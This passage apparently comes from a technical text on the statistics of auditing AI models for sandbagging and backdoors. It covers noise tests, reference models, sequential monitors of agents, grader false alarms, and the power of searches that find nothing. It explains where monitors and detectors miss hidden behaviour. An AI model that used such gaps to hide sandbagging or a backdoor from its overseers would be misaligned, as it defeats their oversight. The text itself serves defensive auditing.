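An auditor could fit an empirical null to the scores of 500 noised copies. If the scores of every pair of copies are equally correlated, the spread in the middle of the histogram reflects only the part of the score that the copies don't share, so the auditor would not have to estimate the correlation separately.

The method works poorly for noise tests for two reasons. Strong noise damages many of the copies, which widens the histogram and can hide a real jump. The auditor can reduce this problem by fitting the null separately at each noise level, but the procedure of Tice and colleagues has only five copies per level. And if noise restores the hidden ability in a large share of the copies, those copies are counted as part of the null. Even without these problems, the middle of a histogram does not directly show the shape of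 the tail. An alarm threshold for 500 trials lies near the 1 in 10,000 level, and the auditor can estimate it only by assuming a normal curve.

An empirical null, like a permutation test, uses only data from the suspect model, so it can't show whether a benign model would have produced an equally striking copy.

### Clean models with the same ancestry

Developers often fine-tune a public base model, meaning they train it further for a particular task. An auditor who has the same base model can fine-tune several clean copies and see how much they differ from one another. These copies are a much closer substitute for the missing known-good model than the suspect model's own classes are, because they go through the whole procedure.

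*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses this kind of null. Its statistic measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token (a word fragment) at several places in the network. The raw values were nearly useless because every fine-tune of the same base model changes the response to many of the same tokens. Across the vocabulary, the values for two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so a token with a high value in the suspect model may also have a high value in any clean model.

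For each token, the method subtracts the average over the clean models and divides by the standard deviation. It needs at least five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference model. Five models form ten pairs, and the method calculates the statistic for every pair, including the maximum over places in the network, which controls for the full search. However, ten pairs made from five models contain much less information than ten independent comparisons.

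The alarm threshold is the highest value from clean models that were not used to build the null. Of six other clean models, two crossed it, and both had been trained at a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less. The null described differences between pairs of models whose weights had changed by the usual amount, so it did not fit these two.

When the researcher rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size in the clean models, none of the six crossed the threshold. Rescaling is a sensible fix, because the overall size of the changes has nothing to do with a backdoor. But the researcher devised it in response to two known false alarms, then tested it on a set that included the same two models. An auditor seldom knows exactly how a suspect model was trained, and rescaling might not help if the training differed in a way that changes the pattern of the weights and not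 just the size of the changes, such as a different mixture of data.

Thresholds are also unreliable when they come from few clean models. For one of the three architectures in the study, the threshold comes from a single held-out clean model. If that model and a new clean one are exchangeable, the new one has an even chance of exceeding the threshold.

The places in the network also differ in how much they vary by chance. The highest value a clean model produced ranged from 0.9 at one place to 14.7 at another, so the maximum over all places depends mainly on the most variable ones. Dividing each value by the clean maximum at the same place, to correct for this, made the method worse. This was partly because two clean models could differ by a factor of two or three at the same place, so the divisor was mostly noise.

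An auditor without any clean models can try to make some from the suspect, as *CSO-LLM* does to choose its settings. It fine-tunes ten copies of the suspect on clean data and another ten with a known backdoor added, then looks for settings that catch the added backdoor while flagging fewer than 10% of the supposedly clean copies. If the suspect already has a backdoor, the clean copies may well have inherited it. The procedure would then count correct alarms on those copies as false alarms, and would favour settings that miss the original backdoor.

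The most experience with reference models comes from TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that statistical analysis of weights works best on smaller models when sets of reference models are available, and that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. It also reports that a detector for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fails on another, such as language processing. A null estimated from small image classifiers is therefore poor evidence about a large language model.

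The programme also found that "clean" is an imprecise label. Models can learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these exploitable shortcuts natural Trojans. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar in models that recognise three-dimensional shapes, where their test flagged 2 of 10 clean models.

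If an auditor removes models with natural Trojans from the reference set, they will underestimate the false-alarm rate. If they keep those models, the threshold rises and the test may miss planted backdoors. The better choice depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor checking for tampering should keep natural Trojans in the null, because untampered models have them too. If the aim is to find out whether the model is safe to use, the auditor should look for natural Trojans as well as planted backdoors.

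Another difficulty, Wang and colleagues point out, is that anyone with a clean model for the same task could use it instead of the suspect. This is true for a small downloaded classifier. It matters less to a company checking whether its new, most capable model is sandbagging, since older models can't replace it. But for the same reason, the company has no clean model of equal ability to use as a reference.

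### A trusted model of a different kind

An auditor who can't obtain clean relatives may still have a model known to be harmless. In the auditing game, the blue team had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while most of the suspects came from larger models of other kinds. The rules barred the team from working out which models the suspects came from, since it could then have compared each suspect with its original. Real auditors face the same restriction if the developer never had, or does not share, a version without the hidden behaviour.

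In Taylor and colleagues' prompt sweep, the gains of sandbagging and benign models overlapped, with no clear separation. Oak, the sandbagger with the narrower target, gained the most, but some benign models had a higher median gain than Cedar, the other sandbagger.

Because the models' scores shifted on different prompts, subtracting the trusted model's shift can add noise. Suppose each of sixteen prompts shifts a benign suspect's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best prompt then raises the score by about 7 points on average. If the trusted model's shifts on the same prompts have the same standard deviation but are independent of the suspect's, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the largest difference averages 10. Subtracting prompt by prompt reduces the noise only if the correlation between the two models' shifts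 is above 0.5.

Comparing the suspect's best gain with the trusted model's best gain avoids this problem, because the two gains can come from different prompts. The comparison still assumes that both models are equally sensitive to prompts. And a single trusted model provides only one best gain, so the auditor can't tell how much the best gain varies across benign models.

A trusted model's score can also mislead an auditor about how well a suspect model should perform. The red team included noughts and crosses because the small trusted model won or drew 97% of its games against a perfect opponent, while some much larger models did worse. A benign suspect that looked more capable than the trusted model but lost more often would seem to be holding back. In the first phase, the blue team put the probability of sandbagging on this task at 80% for one benign model and 90% for another.

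Expectations also misled the team in the opposite direction, toward a false alarm. The padded copy of the trusted model had the same abilities as the original, so comparing the two should have cleared it. But the extra layers made the copy look like a larger model, and the team became suspicious when it was no more capable than the small one. The team had the trusted model available but didn't know it was the right comparison. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the team's prior expectations played a part.

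A trusted model is more useful as a counterexample. When the blue team trained the trusted model on one correct demonstration, its score on part of BIG-Bench Hard rose by ten points. A gain of that size can therefore have an innocent cause and doesn't justify an accusation by itself. A smaller gain in the trusted model would not have proved that a ten-point gain in the suspect had a guilty cause. For a noise test, the most informative trusted model is one with the same baseline accuracy as the suspect.

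### Data that should be harmless

An auditor can estimate the null from the suspect model itself instead of from a second model. The auditor measures the suspect's behaviour on inputs that should not trigger misbehaviour, and compares it with the behaviour on the inputs of interest. This keeps the model the same, but assumes that the two sets of inputs differ only in whether they trigger the hidden behaviour.

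The blue team relied on this assumption when it used *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether it is being deceptive. Probe scores mean little on their own, so the team compared them with each model's scores on a small set of harmless conversations. Maple, a benign model, had raised scores by this standard, which made the team more suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues later repeated the comparison with Alpaca, a larger and more varied set of ordinary requests, and the difference disappeared. The probe and the model were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of harmless conversations had caused the false alarm.

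A simulation in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows how badly such a comparison can fail. The simulated system, which is not a language model, makes decisions under changing demand, and a detector compares its recent behaviour with a stored reference. The detector raised an alarm on 29 of 45 batches of data in which nobody had planted a fault. An auditor who knew only that the data were clean would calculate a false-alarm rate of 64%.

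The reference data came from a period of medium demand, and the batches came from three levels of demand:

| Demand when the system produced the data | Matches the reference | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 15 of 15 |
| Medium | Yes | 0 of 15 |
| High | No | 14 of 15 |

The 64% figure describes none of the three levels, and a different mixture of batches could have produced almost any other figure. The detector was working properly, because its purpose was to detect when current data no longer resembled the reference. The alarms would be false only if someone took them as evidence of a fault. Zhu and Chang therefore recommend naming the exact distribution used as the null when reporting an alarm rate, since "clean", "benign" and "no fault" can mean different things.

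A mismatch can cause missed detections as well as false alarms. Suppose an auditor measures how much noise changes a model's scores on an easy general-knowledge test to set the null for a hard chemistry test. If the model answers 95% of the easy questions correctly, noise can raise that score by at most 5 percentage points, and an ordinary chance gain on the chemistry test will look suspicious. If the general-knowledge test is very short, chance gains on it will be large, and a real effect on a longer chemistry test may look ordinary.

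Before looking for faults, Zhu and Chang's procedure also checked whether each combination of component and demand level had enough clean data for a comparison. It recorded the 17 of 72 combinations that did not as not evaluated, instead of counting them as free of faults. An auditor without a suitable reference can similarly omit the p-value, which no available data can support, and report the suspect's best score and the size of the search.

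## False alarms when a monitor checks again and again

Some monitors score each step of an AI agent's work, such as a command or a line of reasoning, and raise an alarm as soon as one score crosses a threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the same as comparing the run's largest score with the threshold. If each step of a benign agent's run has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

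In practice, steps are rarely independent, because the monitor often rereads everything the agent has done so far. This dependence lowers the false alarm rate, but a threshold that works on short tasks can still fail on long ones. A Bonferroni correction requires the number of steps in advance, and we may not know whether a run will take five steps or 5,000.

### Rare behaviour in many transcripts

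The same thing happens when an auditor has a grader, usually another language model, search finished transcripts for a rare behaviour. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. Out of 10,000 transcripts, it flags about ten even if the AI model never misbehaves. If the model misbehaves once and the grader catches it, only about one flag in eleven is correct.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, the company's graders ran 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures, 94% of which a second model did not confirm. Because the second model could also be wrong, the team checked the 4,002 flags that 21 graders raised on 2,482 artificial test cases and found that only 24 were correct.

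The team then reworded the grading instructions to count only clear failures, chose the best model for each kind of failure, and often required up to five runs of the same grader to agree. This left 88 flags, 43 of them correct. The share of evaluations that ended in a false flag fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%.

Repeating the grader removes only errors that vary from run to run. If a grader errs at random 1% of the time, three runs all make the same mistake once in a million cases. If the instructions are ambiguous, all three may misread them the same way. Requiring agreement also means missing more real failures. A grader that catches a real failure 90% of the time, independently on each run, catches it five times in a row only 59% of the time. MagicSchool's final graders caught all 570 invented severe failures, but the team had designed those to be unmistakable.

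An auditor who wants to know how common a behaviour is can correct the count instead of checking each flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies the blind spots of AI graders, recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator for this:

true share = (share flagged − f)/(s − f),

where f is the share of harmless transcripts that the grader flags and s is the share of real cases it catches. If the grader flags 1.2% of transcripts, with f = 1% and s = 80%, the estimate is 0.25%. But if f is really 1.2%, the estimate is zero. Measuring an f of about 1% to within a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 10,000 transcripts that the auditor knows to be harmless.

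### Evidence as a running bet

The auditor of an agent that is still working needs evidence that stays valid however often anyone checks it. Ordinary p-values don't have this property. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a scientist who recalculates a p-value after each new subject and stops when it falls below 0.05. Each p-value is valid on its own, but with most common tests one of them will eventually fall below 0.05 even if there is no effect.

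Sequential testing treats the evidence as money in a betting game. Suppose a checker flags 10% of a benign agent's steps and would flag 30% of a misbehaving agent's. The auditor starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each step, at odds that are fair if the agent is benign. A flag multiplies the money by 30/10 = 3, and a step without a flag multiplies it by 70/90 = 0.78. After t steps the auditor has

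L_t = [q(x_1)/p(x_1)] × … × [q(x_t)/p(x_t)],

where p(x) is the probability of result x for a benign agent and q(x) is its probability for a misbehaving one. This is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better misbehaviour explains the results so far.

For a benign agent, the multiplier averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 70/90 = 1. Whatever has happened so far, the auditor can expect to have the same amount after the next step as now. A process with this property is a *martingale*. If the expected amount may also fall, so that

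E(L_t, given the past) ≤ L_(t−1),

it is a *supermartingale*. The steps don't have to be independent, but p has to give the right probability for the next result given all the earlier ones.

As long as the money can't go below zero, no rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable. Suppose the auditor stops when the money first reaches 1/a dollars, and that this happens with probability P. The final amount then averages at least P/a, but it can't average more than the initial dollar. Therefore

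P(the process ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a.

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains *Ville's inequality*, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, in terms of betting. Someone who makes a series of fair bets has at most an even chance of ever doubling their money. If the auditor starts with one dollar and raises an alarm only when it has become 20, the overall false-alarm rate is at most 5%, whether there are ten steps or a million.

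| Step | Flag | Money in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.78 |
| 2 | yes | 2.33 |
| 3 | yes | 7.00 |
| 4 | no | 5.44 |
| 5 | yes | 16.33 |
| 6 | no | 12.70 |
| 7 | yes | 38.11 |

In this run the alarm goes off at step 7. More generally, three flags in the first four steps will set it off, as will four in the first nine, five in the first 14, and so on. A benign agent sets off the alarm in about 3% of runs, however long they last. The figure is below 5% because the money usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. A misbehaving agent sets off the alarm after about 22 steps on average.

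Constant checking can reduce the data a test needs. In an example by Ramdas and Wang, a fixed-sample test needs 280 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with 5% error rates in both directions. A sequential test that raises an alarm if its statistic reaches 20, and stops without one if it falls to 0.05, needs fewer than 140 tosses on average for either coin. If the auditor fixes the maximum length beforehand, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the alarm threshold below 1/a, but monitoring beyond that length may break the guarantee.

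### Why averages are safe and maxima are not

An auditor may want to run several bets at once, for instance against different kinds of misbehaviour. An *e-process* is a non-negative process whose expected value when the auditor stops is at most 1 under the null model, whatever rule the auditor uses to decide when to stop. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, even if they depend on one another, so raising an alarm when the average reaches 20 still limits the false-alarm rate to 5%.

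Taking the largest payoff from many bets breaks the guarantee. Suppose a search makes 500 independent one-dollar bets, each of which pays 500 dollars with probability 1/500 and otherwise nothing. Every bet is fair, but at least one wins in 63% of searches, so the largest payoff exceeds 20 dollars that often. The average payoff in dollars equals the number of winning bets, which is usually between zero and two and almost never reaches 20.

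Averaging makes it harder to detect one strong result among many weak ones. If only one of 500 processes grows, it has to reach 10,000 before the average reaches 20, the same threshold as with a Bonferroni correction. In the example with flags, this takes about 40 more steps. Averaging does better than Bonferroni when several processes grow together.

Ville's inequality covers the maximum of a single process over time, so an alarm remains valid even if the auditor's wealth later falls. But the auditor can't treat a past peak as current evidence and keep betting from there. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) compares this to a nearly bankrupt gambler who points to past wealth as proof of skill. According to *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024), the expected peak can grow without limit even when the null model is true.

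They also warn that every process must remain valid given all the information the auditor uses to decide when to stop. One process in their paper is valid if the decision to stop depends only on certain summaries of the data. When they instead stopped it after five zeros in a row in the raw data, its value averaged 1.39 under the null model. An auditor who bets on summary scores but decides when to stop by reading the transcripts could make the same mistake.

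### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for agents that answer questions and solve maths problems. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores how likely the run is to end in a correct answer. The null model is a run that will succeed, so a false alarm would stop an agent that was going to answer correctly. The researchers estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled runs, using a simple classifier that predicts failure from the scores so far.

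An estimated ratio is not an exact martingale, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. The researchers therefore take successful runs that they did not use to train the classifier, record the largest ratio in each, and set the threshold near the top of these maxima. They add a margin in case the sample is unusual. With their settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs for this stage and a 1% limit requires 765, and the monitor never raises an alarm if there are fewer runs than required.

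They tested the method on six datasets with three agents. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the verifier's score ever falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a form of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
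| Verifier's score with a threshold set on whole runs | 12% | 36% |

The version with Ville's threshold stayed within its limits on only two of the six datasets. Another method first corrected the verifier's scores so that, for example, 40% of runs with a score of 0.4 would succeed. It also exceeded its limits, because this correction doesn't determine how many successful runs get a low score at some point. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and is right about both groups. An alarm at any score below 1% would stop the whole first group, which contains about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

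A 40% limit is far too high for a safety alarm that people have to investigate. The table also compares the methods at different actual false-alarm rates. The last method caught few failing runs partly because it raised few alarms overall.

### One threshold for the whole run

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether estimating a likelihood ratio is worth the effort. Their monitor uses the verifier's scores directly and raises an alarm the first time one falls below a fixed threshold. To set it, they take n runs known to be safe and choose the highest threshold for which

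(number of safe runs that raise an alarm + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the limit.

Each run counts once, no matter how many of its steps cross the threshold, so the calibration covers the maximum over time. With 99 safe runs and a 5% limit, at most four of them may raise an alarm. The formula matches the form of the permutation p-value, with safe runs in place of shuffles. It limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for most individual samples.

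The researchers compared both versions with E-valuator on maths problems and on two collections of harmful exchanges. All the methods stayed within their limits except the variant of E-valuator that uses the plain 1/a threshold. That variant exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on maths solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model that got 26% of the problems right. The stricter single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator, and caught them earlier, on average about halfway through.

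This disagrees with the HotpotQA result, where a calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. Better scores may explain the difference. Schirmer and colleagues used a verifier trained to check steps in maths, while the HotpotQA verifier was a general model asked to state a probability. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the maths verifier with Mistral's stated confidence, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to around 50%.

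Both guarantees apply to a single run. A company that monitors 10,000 benign runs a day with a 5% limit per run should expect up to 500 false alarms daily. To keep the chance of any false alarm that day below 5%, each run would need a limit of 1 in 200,000, and calibration would then need about 200,000 safe runs under the formula above.

### When deployment differs from the calibration data

Both methods need labelled runs from the same source as the runs they will monitor. An answer key provides the labels for maths problems, but an auditor looking for hidden misbehaviour may not know which runs were benign. Any misbehaving runs mislabelled as safe loosen the threshold.

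Even correct labels can go out of date when the tasks, the agent or the verifier change. In the betting example, suppose the checker starts to flag 15% of a benign agent's steps instead of 10%. Each flag still triples the money, although the fair multiplier is now lower, and more than a quarter of long benign runs end in an alarm. At 20%, every benign run ends in an alarm if it goes on long enough. Changes can be much larger. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's graders, the share of answers that passed the grader's test for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the company's product had not become less accurate.

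One defence is to bet against a range of benign behaviour, since no single figure described all the clean data in the reference mismatch discussed earlier. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires the false-alarm limit to hold for every process that the reference model allows. An auditor who allows for any benign flag rate up to 15% multiplies the money by 30/15 = 2 after a flag and by 70/85 = 0.82 otherwise. The multiplier averages at most 1 for every rate in that range, so the money is a supermartingale and the 5% limit holds. However, a misbehaving agent now takes about 45 steps to set off the alarm instead of 22.

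The auditor can also test for drift directly. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a separate e-process that measures evidence against the claim that nothing has drifted. To test the benign flag rate for drift this way, the auditor would have to keep labelling a sample of new runs for as long as the monitor is in use.

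## Power, and what to report when there is no baseline

Every correction that prevents false alarms also makes real effects harder to catch, so an auditor needs to know how likely a search was to succeed. Suppose noise exposes a hidden ability in a fraction π of the copies, and an exposed copy crosses the corrected threshold with probability q. If the copies are independent, the probability that at least one exposed copy sets off the alarm is

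1 − (1 − πq)^N.

With π = 2% and q = 80%, five copies give a power of 8% and 100 copies give 80%.

In this formula, q falls as N grows because the threshold rises, so extra trials have a drawback. In the next table, scores are normally distributed, an exposed copy averages 3 standard deviations above the rest, and the overall false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Trials N | Threshold, in standard deviations | q | Power if 2% of trials are exposed |
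|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.32 | 75% | 7% |
| 20 | 2.80 | 58% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.28 | 39% | 54% |
| 500 | 3.71 | 24% | 91% |

Each new noise vector has a fresh 2% chance of exposing the ability, so adding vectors raises power despite the higher threshold. But in a search over a fixed list, if only one layer of a network reveals the ability, the power is q, and every irrelevant setting the auditor adds lowers it. MDRC's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes*, written for researchers who test social programmes, makes a similar distinction. More tests reduce the chance of detecting any particular effect, but they need not reduce power defined in other ways.

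An auditor with a limited budget also has to choose between more copies and more questions. Suppose the budget is 50,000 answers, and noise lifts 2% of the copies from guessing to a true accuracy of 40%:

| Copies | Questions per copy | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 68% |
| 500 | 100 | 95% |
| 250 | 200 | over 98% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 64% |

With 50 questions, lucky guessers outscore most of the exposed copies. With 50 copies, there may be no exposed copy to find.

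### The smallest effect a search can detect

A useful summary of a design is the smallest effect that it detects with 80% power. For normal scores this is

(threshold + 0.84) × standard error,

with the threshold in standard deviations. The 0.84 puts the exposed copy's average far enough above the threshold for it to cross 80% of the time. With the 4.3-point standard error of a model that guesses on 100 questions, the smallest detectable gain is about 11 points for one copy chosen in advance and about 20 points for one exposed copy among 500. The exact binomial thresholds, 33 and 43 correct answers, raise these figures to about 12 and 22 points. With 1,000 questions, the 20 points shrink to about 6.

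If noise exposes 2% of the 500 copies, there are about ten chances to cross the threshold, and each needs only a 16% probability of success. The smallest detectable gain is then about 12 points, almost as small as for a single planned trial.

### Using all the trials instead of the best one

The maximum uses only the highest score. An auditor could instead average all the scores or count how many exceed some moderate level. The next table compares these statistics on 500 independent normal trials, with each statistic's false-alarm rate set to at most 5%. The count raises an alarm if 18 or more trials exceed 2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce about 11.

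| What is there to find | Maximum | Mean | Count above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial raised by 5 standard deviations | 91% | 8% | 7% |
| 25 trials raised by 2 | 69% | 72% | 92% |
| 100 trials raised by 1 | 31% | over 99% | 94% |

No statistic is best in every setting. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) cites a general result that any method whose outcome always moves in the same direction as the individual p-values is best in some setting.

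The count depends on an arbitrary cutoff, and *higher criticism* removes the need to choose one. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist is proud that 11 out of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed standardising the difference between the two counts. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, do this at every significance level and keep the largest value. If p_(i) is the i-th smallest of N p-values, the statistic is the maximum over i of

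√N × (i/N − p_(i)) / √(p_(i)(1 − p_(i))),

usually taken over the smaller half of the p-values.

With the 25 trials raised by 2 standard deviations, about 23 trials exceed 2 on average, which is 3.6 standard deviations more than chance predicts. Fewer than two exceed 3.5 on average, but chance predicts only 0.12, so the excess is 4.9 standard deviations. The best evidence is therefore well above the raised trials' mean of 2, because ordinary trials become rare faster than raised ones as the threshold rises.

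### When the maximum is as good as any test

Donoho and Jin compared these methods with the best that any test could do. Suppose N^(1−β) of the N trials are raised, all by the same amount, √(2r ln N). As N grows, a test can separate this case from pure chance if r is above the *detection boundary*

- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

Below the boundary, every test fails. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it and does not require β or r as inputs. The maximum succeeds only when r is above (1 − √(1 − β))², whatever β is. It is therefore as good as any test when at most about N^(1/4) trials are raised, but worse than higher criticism when the number is between N^(1/4) and √N. For 500 trials, these limits are about 5 and 22.

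When more than about √N of the trials are raised, pooling all the trials works best. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) prove this in *Global testing under sparse alternatives* for the classical analysis of variance, which in the simplest case adds up the squared scores. Pooling is much worse than the maximum at detecting a single raised trial. It needs an effect on the order of N^(1/4) standard deviations, while the maximum needs about √(2 ln N). For a million trials, these are about 32 and 5.3 standard deviations.

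The boundary is a poor guide to a search of 500 trials, though. For five raised trials it lies at about 1.8 standard deviations, but a test based on the maximum detects them 80% of the time only when the effect is about 3.1 standard deviations. Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, found that the theory is uninformative even for a million observations. Two methods that are equally good in theory differed more in power than either gained from 100 times as much data. Walther recommends simulating the power instead.

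The theory also assumes that every raised trial is raised by the same amount, which puts the maximum at a disadvantage. Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, let the effects vary. If the effects have a distribution with a tail at least as heavy as a normal one, a few of them are large enough to stand out, and the maximum reaches the best possible detection boundary whenever fewer than about √N trials are raised. In simulations with 50,000 trials and such effects, the maximum and higher criticism had nearly the same power. Noise probably frees a hidden ability to different degrees in different copies, so this result suits a noise test better than the equal-effects theory does.

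### Why noise tests should usually keep the maximum

Correlation between copies is a stronger reason to prefer the maximum. Suppose the scores of 500 copies have a correlation of only 0.1, and the auditor compares them with a fixed figure such as the 25% expected from guessing. Thresholds calculated for independent copies then give false alarms 41% of the time for the mean, about 20% for the count, and below 5% for the maximum. Li and Fithian warn that very slight correlation can also make higher criticism raise far too many false alarms.

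Higher criticism is also hard to calibrate. Walther found that thresholds from a limit formula gave false alarms in 18% to 21% of searches, when the nominal rate was 5%. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, recommend simulating the threshold. For 1,000 tests, simulation gives a threshold of 4.77, while the formula gives 3.00.

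Even a simulated threshold depends on the null model. In data on 3,571 genes from leukaemia patients, Donoho and Jin obtained a p-value of about 0.00005 by simulating normal scores and about 0.01 by shuffling the data. Both calculations treat the genes as independent, so the gap probably comes from the distribution of the individual scores. If an auditor compares every copy with the same few clean results, the shared comparison makes the p-values dependent. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts higher criticism to this case.

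Li and Fithian suggest a hybrid test that allots half the false-alarm rate to the maximum and half to the sum of squared scores. For 500 trials, this raises the threshold for the maximum only from 3.71 to 3.89 standard deviations. In a noise test, however, the sum of squares would also react to copies that the noise has damaged. An auditor could replace the sum with the mean score at each mild noise level, provided the threshold comes from simulation or shuffling that accounts for the correlation.

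### What a few clean models can show

These power figures all assume a known false-alarm rate. Auditors often estimate it by running the detector on a few clean models, and the result usually sounds better than it is. If n clean models raise no alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean models, none flagged | False-alarm rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
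| 13 | 21% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The formula assumes that the auditor set the threshold before testing the clean models, and that those models are independent draws from the population the suspect would belong to if it were benign. Six fine-tunes of one base model may behave so similarly that they provide little more evidence than one.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that reconstructs backdoor triggers detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The detection rate of 88% is fairly well established, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 95%, but the false-alarm rate could be anything from zero to 21%.

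The difference matters most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which 100 are poisoned, and the scanner catches 88 of the poisoned ones.

| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 21% | 2,079 | 4% |

The clean results are compatible with all three rows. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model has a backdoor by the power divided by the overall false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that factor is 17.6, but a flagged model is still more likely to be clean than poisoned.

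### What a search that finds nothing establishes

A search without an alarm is evidence too. It multiplies the odds of the hidden behaviour by

(1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

With a power of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the factor is 0.21. An auditor who started with a 10% suspicion of sandbagging should end with about 2.3%. If the power is only 8%, as with five copies in the first example, the factor is 0.97 and the suspicion falls only to 9.7%.

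*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same ratio to judge attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. If an attack procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If it also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failed attack reassuring.

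To measure that success rate, an evaluator needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. The evaluator must also count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial because the prompts are not independent.

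A clean result on a fixed list of prompts shows less when the harm is rarer. If a model produces no harmful answers on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass 59% of the time. Kaur also calculates how well the list separates a given rate from half that rate. A clean run divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14 for 1% against 0.5%, but by only 1.3 for 0.1% against 0.05%.

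Kaur correctly concludes that at a rate of 1%, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is easy to misread because both results are evidence of safety. With 520 prompts, the higher rate of 1% predicts about five harmful answers, so seeing none or only one favours the lower rate.

A search that finds no backdoor can be weak evidence that a model is clean. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in 75 models and gave each one 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Fifty-nine of the models never produced the planted response, and the other 16 produced it at most five times each. An auditor who ran the same prompts would therefore miss 79% of these models. Even if the test never flagged a clean model, finding nothing would lower the odds of a backdoor by only 21%.

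Sampling freely from a model does not solve this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes drawing 512 random texts from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. If the true share of related texts is one in 512, an auditor needs about 820 texts for an 80% chance of seeing at least one. But a single hit in 512 is compatible with shares from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the number needed could be from 150 to 33,000. The auditor would also have to recognise the text as suspicious.

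A clean result also applies only to the kind of input the auditor tested. Kaur points out that it gives no upper bound on harm in actual use unless something links the test prompts to what users will ask.

### Does measured power carry over?

Power measured on a positive control is useful only if the suspect would respond the same way. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a study of industrial alarms, gives a reason for caution. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and on a real test facility cooled by liquid sodium, using the same method to generate simulated attacks for both.

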